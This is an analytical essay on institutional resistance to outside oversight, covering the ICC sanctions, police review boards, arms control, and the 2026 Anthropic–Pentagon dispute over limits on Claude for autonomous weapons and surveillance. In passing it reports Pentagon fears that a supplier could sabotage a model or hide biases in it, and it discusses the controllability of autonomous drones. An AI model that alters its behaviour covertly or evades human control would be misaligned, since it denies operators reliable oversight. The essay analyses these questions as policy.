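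On October 9 the US government sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court (ICC). Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’*, reported that this cut the court off from dollars, financial services and technology companies. The Treasury exempted some information technology services and the court's pension plan, and for 180 days it allowed dealings that keep the court running (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court*). "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," Rubio said (quoted in Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*).

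Rubio's reasons also point to self-protection. According to DW, he said the court threatened Americans who enforce President Trump's immigration policies or attack suspected drug boats at sea. He also had an ally to protect, since the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in 2024.

### Police unions and civilian review boards

American cities usually set up a civilian review board after a scandal. The board takes complaints about the police, reviews the department's investigations or sometimes conducts its own. Police unions have fought these boards for decades. In 1966 New York's police union forced a referendum on a board with a civilian majority, and voters abolished the board. In 2023 the union in Austin, Texas, spent nearly $1 million opposing stronger oversight, which 79 percent of voters approved, according to the advocacy newsletter Protect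 and Serve.

Police now accept civilian oversight boards much more readily than they accept giving those boards power. *Civilian Oversight*, an evidence review by the Council on Criminal Justice, cites a survey in which 79 percent of big-city departments had some form of civilian oversight. Only six of the boards overseeing the 50 largest police agencies had any power to discipline officers. Very few boards anywhere can compel officers to testify, and union contracts often restrict what the boards can see.

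We would expect this if officers were protecting themselves, because a board that can only recommend is little threat to their jobs. But police chiefs, who rarely face these complaints themselves, also want to keep control of discipline, as Wilson would expect.

The weak boards seem to have changed little. Krishnamurthy (2023), in *The Democratic Deficit in American Policing*, studied 242 cities with more than 100,000 people between 1980 and 2020. He matched cities that created a board with similar cities that had not, then compared how their policing changed over the next five years. He found no measurable fall in killings by police, in arrests for minor offences or in the racial disparities in those killings and arrests. Police also did not solve more homicides.

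Police killings are rare enough in any one city that such a study could miss a modest improvement. Krishnamurthy blames the boards' lack of power, since almost 90 percent of them could not discipline officers. This is plausible, but so few boards had real power that his data can't show whether strong ones would work. St. Louis had a weak board. In about six years after its creation, the city's police shot 53 people, and the board reviewed none of the shootings.

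Other studies are slightly more encouraging. The Council on Criminal Justice describes a study of eight cities in which complaints had 78 percent higher odds of success where an independent body reviewed them, though an earlier study found the reverse. In a 2019 study of 80 jurisdictions, boards were associated with smaller racial disparities in killings by police and in arrests for disorderly conduct, especially where the boards had broad powers to investigate. That study did not account for other changes in policing over the same years, so the boards may not have been the cause.

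Civilian oversight boards do not reliably win public trust either. *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy* (Mourtgos and Adams, 2025), a survey experiment with 2,503 people, found that a board's involvement did not generally make the police seem more legitimate. When a board contradicted the police chief, trust in both could fall. Cato Institute's *How Mayors, Police Unions, Cops Rig Civilian Review Boards* argues that a powerless board mainly protects politicians from criticism. If that is right, agreeing to a weak board can be a way of resisting oversight.

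### When resistance is right

Outsiders sometimes do not know enough to set good limits. Many members of police boards lack the training to run an investigation, and a lock designed without the armed forces' help might have failed in a war. Senator Kelly proposed requiring manual control of jammed weapons, but such control may often be impossible.

Outsiders may also suffer no harm if a limit leads to defeat. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, and most of them gave up little by doing so. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving. They all border Russia, which never joined. Their decision will probably put civilians at risk for years, but a government that expects an invasion can reasonably object when countries far from the front tell it which weapons to give up.

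Badly timed oversight can also lead to deaths at home. Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer (2020) studied federal and state investigations of American police departments. Crime fell after most of them. But they estimated that five investigations prompted by nationally publicized police killings were followed by almost 900 additional homicides over two years. Their leading explanation is that officers sharply reduced their contact with the public. They could not fully separate the effect of the investigations from that of the public anger that set them off, but their findings are a good reason not to assume that more scrutiny is always safer.

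Finally, outsiders may not answer to voters. Americans can vote out a president who fights an unjust war, but not an ICC prosecutor. The same complaint came up in the 2026 disputes over military AI, when a company tried to limit what the Pentagon did with its model.

These are good arguments about who should review an institution and how, but they do not show that it can review itself. The people who know most about a failure are often the ones it would embarrass, as the Australian inquiry into killings by special forces found. Blair writes that missile crews slept on duty long before they were allowed to, breaking the rule that two people must watch each other near nuclear controls, and that the Air Force knowingly ignored it.

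He also cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, which became public only through a freedom of information request. They ranged from equipment faults to intentional violations of safety rules. The list gives some support to both sides. The Air Force's own staff had recorded the incidents, so self-policing was real, but outsiders could not judge how well it worked until they obtained the records.

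A lack of expertise is also easier to fix than a conflict of interest. A review board can hire former detectives and a court can call military witnesses, but hiring experts does not remove the conflict when someone investigates close colleagues.

### Why demand obedience from machines and refuse it to others?

Armed forces want weapons that stop on command, keep complete logs and never exceed their orders, but they object when an outsider wants to stop them, read their logs or define their orders. Obedient weapons and weak courts both leave decisions with the commander. Wilson's theory predicts both demands, because an agency that values its autonomy wants to control its tools and avoid being controlled by its supervisors.

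Whether the difference is fair is a separate question. People have a moral standing that drones lack. A soldier has a right to a fair trial and should not be punished for someone else's crime, while an army can read a drone's memory, switch it off or scrap it without a hearing. This is a good reason to control machines more tightly than people, but not to exempt an institution from review. A soldier's rights concern how investigators and courts treat the soldier, and do not entitle an air force to hide whether its locks work.

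Elected governments also have a democratic standing that machines and foreign judges lack. Trachtenberg (2021), in *Clarifying the Issue of Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*, defends the president's sole power to order a nuclear strike on these grounds, as an expression of civilian control. But this standing belongs to the elected leaders, not to everyone who works for them. Democratic standing was a reason to install the locks promptly when Kennedy ordered them, and a reason for the Austin police to accept stronger oversight when the city's voters backed it. In practice, elected leaders often defer to the specialists they are supposed to control. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* warns that presidents' concessions to military expertise make civilian control of nuclear weapons precarious.

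A government's democratic mandate is also a weaker argument against outside limits when its forces act abroad. The patients who died in the Kunduz hospital had no vote in American elections, and Afghanistan had joined the ICC in 2003. An elected government has a fair claim to try its own soldiers first, and the court's rules already allow that. It is harder to see why being elected should make a government the only judge of what its troops do in another country. Elections also can't be the main cause of the resistance, since Russia and China stay out of the court too.

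Outside limits matter more when machines that always follow orders replace soldiers, who can refuse an order or report a crime. A government that wants such machines therefore has a weaker case for also avoiding oversight by courts, inspectors and legislatures.

### Limits that institutions have accepted

States have accepted intrusive limits when both sides had to keep them and inspectors could check that they did. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each country let the other's inspectors visit its bases and live beside one of its missile factories for years. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Russia denied the accusation.

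Two other treaties offer a rough test of Jervis's theory. The 1972 convention on biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining it. The 1993 convention on chemical weapons created an international inspectorate, which confirmed in 2023 that member states had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Even so, Syria hid part of its stock after joining and used chemical weapons again. Governments gave up far more under the treaty that let them check on one another, though the two kinds of weapon also differ in other ways, such as how easy they are to hide.

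Verification matters less when the limit does not involve a rival. Commanders accepted nuclear locks when the locks let them disperse their weapons and, later, employ fewer crews. Britain could accept the ICC more easily because its own courts would have the first chance to act.

Aviation uses confidential reporting to give people less reason to hide their mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own errors to a confidential system run by NASA, not by the agency that can suspend their licences. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, though crimes and accidents do not qualify. Armed forces could treat near misses with autonomous weapons in the same way, since an operator who expects a reprimand has a reason to stay silent. This would be wrong for serious crimes, because the victims also have a claim to see someone held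 accountable.

Limits on autonomy are unusually hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that does not. Even if the inspector reads the software, the army can install a different version afterward. States could more easily limit things that inspectors can count, such as large armed drones and their launchers. They could also agree to keep sealed records of each attack for investigators to open after an incident, although an enemy might learn from those records how the drone's sensors work and how to fool them.

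## Who gets to limit military AI?

In 2026, a company, a president, two congressional committees and a conference of 128 countries tried to influence what armed forces may do with AI. The Pentagon fought the company's limits the hardest, even though the company had the least formal power.

### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usual rules to let these customers use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual.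 Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two.

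The wording matters because the law permits a great deal. Suppose senior officials approve a swarm that hunts for tanks without supervision, as Directive 3000.09 allows. The Pentagon could run the swarm's planning software on Claude under an "all lawful uses" contract, but it would need another model under Anthropic's terms. An agency could also lawfully buy location records from data brokers. A few analysts could use them to follow a handful of suspects, but with an AI model the agency could compile a file on everyone in a city, possibly without breaking any law.

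On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

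Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

### The government's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He and Trump argued that the elected commander-in-chief and the people he appoints decide how the country fights, and that a supplier's terms of service should not add to the limits in the Constitution and the law. This argument has some force, because companies that make missiles do not usually get a say in where the armed forces fire them, and voters cannot remove a company's chief executive.

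Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. He is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. In a court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If exceptions would have worked that way, the arrangement was a bad one for a military emergency, because an officer with ninety seconds to decide cannot wait for a supplier to answer the phone.

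The main written justification for the designation is a four-page memorandum by Michael. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war, and that the model could contain hidden biases. He also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation that their contract allowed.

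Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, supported the government in court and made a more moderate version of the argument about dependence. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of software that military missions depend on.

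### Anthropic's case

Amodei agreed publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the limit on autonomous weapons mainly by saying that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that legislators had not written existing law with AI's abilities in mind. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from knowing how the models fail, not from "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

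Anthropic had a good answer to the charge that it might sabotage Claude. A model does not change after delivery, and Anthropic cannot remotely alter it or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it first. The government did not rebut this evidence and eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

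Anthropic also said the government was punishing it for speaking out, and some of the government's actions supported that claim. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, government agencies began working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, for cyber defence.

Anthropic's argument about reliability gets weaker as models improve. If tests showed that Claude chose targets more accurately than soldiers, the company would need a different reason to keep the limit. Amodei has offered one, writing that democracies need "bright red lines" on autonomous weapons and surveillance to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The Pentagon can more reasonably object to a supplier making this political judgement than to a supplier warning that its product does not work.

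### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing military purchases during a war. The two courts reached opposite results within a month.

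| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court, one judge | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company, and a designation under an older law | A designation under a 2018 law |
| Ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
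| Main reason | The government had punished the company for its speech | The Pentagon could reasonably see a security risk |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech and denied it a chance to respond before imposing the penalties. The older law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not meet that definition. The Pentagon also admitted procedural errors, and its records did not show what milder measures it had considered. But Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

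The majority in Washington deferred more to the Pentagon. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the court then found "ample support" for the designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

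If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it cannot order those contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. Other suppliers still have reason to worry. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, criticised the September ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. The concern about black boxes would apply to every leading AI model, so the supply-chain-risk label may depend on how much the Pentagon trusts the company.

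### How much can a company enforce?

A company can enforce its limits only by refusing to sell, ending a contract or suing over a breach. If it cannot see how the customer uses its model, it may never learn of a breach. Refusing to sell works only if the customer cannot buy something similar elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. Suppose four companies sell good enough models and each has a 70 percent chance of insisting on a limit. If they decide independently, the chance that all four insist is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. But companies watch one another, so one refusal could encourage others or give a rival an opportunity. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, although some OpenAI and Google employees later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

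Anthropic's limits were narrower than the argument about them suggested, and they did not keep Claude out of war. Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. If people approved the targets, neither limit would have applied.

Wilson's theory that agencies guard their autonomy best explains the Pentagon's reaction. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". If so, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would have changed little about the Pentagon's operations in early 2026. The Pentagon objected to an outsider having a say over its main work, now or later. Fear of prosecution explains almost nothing, since Anthropic could not punish anyone. Huntington's theory about professional officers does not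 fit well either, because political appointees led the fight.

### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum to national security agencies, on June 5, while both lawsuits were pending. It covers suppliers' power, the qualities AI systems must have, and commanders' responsibility.

The White House tells agencies to ensure that no supplier can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Much of this is sensible, because if a supplier could switch off a ship's defences remotely, a hacker or a disgruntled employee might too. But "prevent use" could also cover a contract that forbids some uses, as Anthropic's did. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a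 year, which would let the Pentagon keep a model it needs from a company it distrusts.

NSPM-11 also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. For the tank-hunting swarm, reliability means that the drones do their job in the conditions the Pentagon bought them for, and robustness means that they still work in unexpected smoke or snow. Steerability means that people can shape the software's internal behaviour so that it pursues the objectives they set. Controllability means that people can monitor the swarm and its results and take "corrective action as needed". That could mean ordering a drone to stop in flight, or changing the software a week after a drone hits the wrong tank. NSPM-11 does not specify how quickly people must be able to act or require a person to approve each attack.

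Under the memorandum's accountability rule, commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable", but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. A commander would be accountable under the rule for spying on Americans, but responsibility for a drone that kills civilians abroad would still depend mostly on existing military law, because the memorandum offers little on this beyond a broad requirement that AI systems operate within the law.

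*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* contains separate assessments of NSPM-11 by two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memo settles who controls a delivered system but leaves open who decides what the system may lawfully do. He wants Congress to set the limits. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out.

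*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, is more critical. It points out that President Biden's earlier memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI and required extra checks on others. Trump's memorandum replaced it without listing comparable bans or checks. A classified annex that Trump ordered within 90 days may contain more detailed rules, but outsiders could not use secret rules to hold anyone to account.

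Only the president and the officials under him can enforce NSPM-11. It creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, and a later president can revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's memorandum. This also fits Wilson's theory, because NSPM-11 reduces suppliers' influence over the agencies and leaves responsibility inside the chain of command. An agency has little reason to resist limits that its own leaders write and interpret, and can waive.

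### The overdue rewrite of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 also gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. Three months after the deadline, no news outlet had reported a new version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without publishing it, since Trump did not order publication. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the best public guide to American policy.

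Under the brief instructions for the rewrite, the new directive should follow NSPM-11's policies and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and the Pentagon should review it every year. They would allow anything from small changes in wording to the end of senior review. Horowitz, whose job at the Pentagon included the previous update, told NOTUS that he was not very worried, because the armed forces want weapons that work reliably. That is a good reason to expect careful testing, but it is less reassuring about the choice of targets, since a weapon can reliably attack every vehicle on a road that civilians also use.

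Congressional Democrats were more suspicious. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask what considerations were shaping the update but had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him. He feared that taking people out of targeting decisions would make it easier to kill and to go to war.

The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the armed forces use autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text does not require this, because a commander can exercise the required judgment before launch. If the new version put an operator in the loop for every attack, it would be much stricter than the 2023 version.

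The delay matters more because the Pentagon is moving ahead with the Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon could settle how to organise, buy and supply large drone forces before the public learns whether the rules for using them have changed.

### The Senate and House defence bills

Congress is elected, so it can set limits without raising Hegseth's objection to "unelected tech executives". It can also change what "any lawful use" covers by banning a use of AI. A company that has accepted the Pentagon's wording then no longer has to permit that use, and the ban applies to every other supplier.

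The armed services committees of the two chambers took different approaches in June. The Senate committee wrote detailed rules into its annual defence bill, including powers to supervise and stop weapons and a ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions. The bill would also write the directive's review process into law, so that the Pentagon could not abolish it alone. The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update its policy and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the details to the Pentagon, as Liang describes. The committee approved that version late on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Trump ordered an update himself the next day, so the House bill's requirement for one would add little.

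If the Pentagon used the tank-hunting swarm without giving its operators adequate monitoring data, that would probably be illegal under the Senate committee's text, unless one of the bill's exceptions applied. Under the House version, it would be prohibited only if the Pentagon had written its own rule against it, and the Pentagon could later change that rule.

The Senate committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI, and its Republican majority accepted provisions that Democrats had mostly written. The Senate text's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in several separate Democratic bills. The text also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds, which could leave too few people to run the tests even if Congress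 made them mandatory.

The Senate bill stalled in July, when a motion to begin debate failed. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated December 8, appears to be a compromise between the two chambers. Its procurement and research sections cover standards for autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for unmanned ships. None of the headings in those sections mentions human judgment or nuclear launch, so if the Senate committee's limits survived, they are elsewhere in the bill. The text still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

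Congress has better means of enforcement than a company. It can hold hearings, withhold money and, under the Senate text, require reports of failures and near misses. But it depends on the Pentagon for most of its information, and someone harmed by an illegal drone strike would rarely be able to sue. Horowitz notes growing concern that parts of the Trump administration might not feel bound by Congress's rules.

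The House committee's deference fits Huntington's idea that elected leaders should leave the conduct of war to professionals. Wilson would expect the Pentagon to prefer the committee's version too, because that would let it keep control of its own rules. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, gave a reason closer to Jervis's, telling NOTUS that any policy has to account for what adversaries are doing. He also warned that new technology could make a policy outdated within six months. That is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a law that takes a year to pass, but a rule about who is responsible for an attack does not go out of date so quickly.

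### The Geneva conference

A treaty could limit several countries at once, which would help ease the fear that rivals will gain an advantage. The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva for a week in November to decide what to do next, after their expert group had agreed on non-binding elements. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026.

The main countries wanted different things:

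- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a legally binding agreement.
- Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and raised procedural objections.
- The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist.
- China was harder to place. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say whether the rules should be binding.

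Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. If all of them belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, that is about three-quarters of its members. But the convention operates by consensus, so the 98 states could not start treaty negotiations while Russia and the United States were opposed.

The conference ended on November 21 with a mandate for the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The members put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster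 than diplomacy.

Some call the new mandate progress, with reason, because it asks for an instrument, while the previous one asked only for "elements" of one. But at the previous pace of ten formal days a year, the group would have only 20 days for the work. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria had warned at the September meeting that another round of discussion without a commitment to negotiate would not settle the remaining disagreements. The members will also decide by consensus what to do with the result, so Russia and the United States will have another chance to block a binding version.

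Even a binding protocol would be hard to enforce. It would apply only to countries that joined it, and the convention has no inspectors to check whether a drone waits for a person's approval. Jervis's theory explains why a government might refuse to give up useful weapons on those terms, but it explains Russia's stated position less well. A government that mainly feared cheating would probably ask for inspections, but the Russian delegate's September statement did not mention them. His wish to let each state choose its own methods of human control seems closer to the behavior of Wilson's agencies, which resist outsiders even when those outsiders cannot punish them.

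In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wants suppliers to rely on the law instead of adding their own limits, while American diplomats in Geneva resist new binding law on autonomous weapons. Each position is defensible separately, but together they leave the limits mostly to existing law, which has few rules specific to autonomous weapons, and to the executive's interpretation of it.

The states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, without its consensus rule. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to ban either weapon. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons could still make them harder to sell, or to use alongside allies who had joined, but it would not bind the countries building the most advanced ones. Russia's delegate said in September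 that discussing the issue in any other forum, where Russia would lose its veto, would be "counterproductive".
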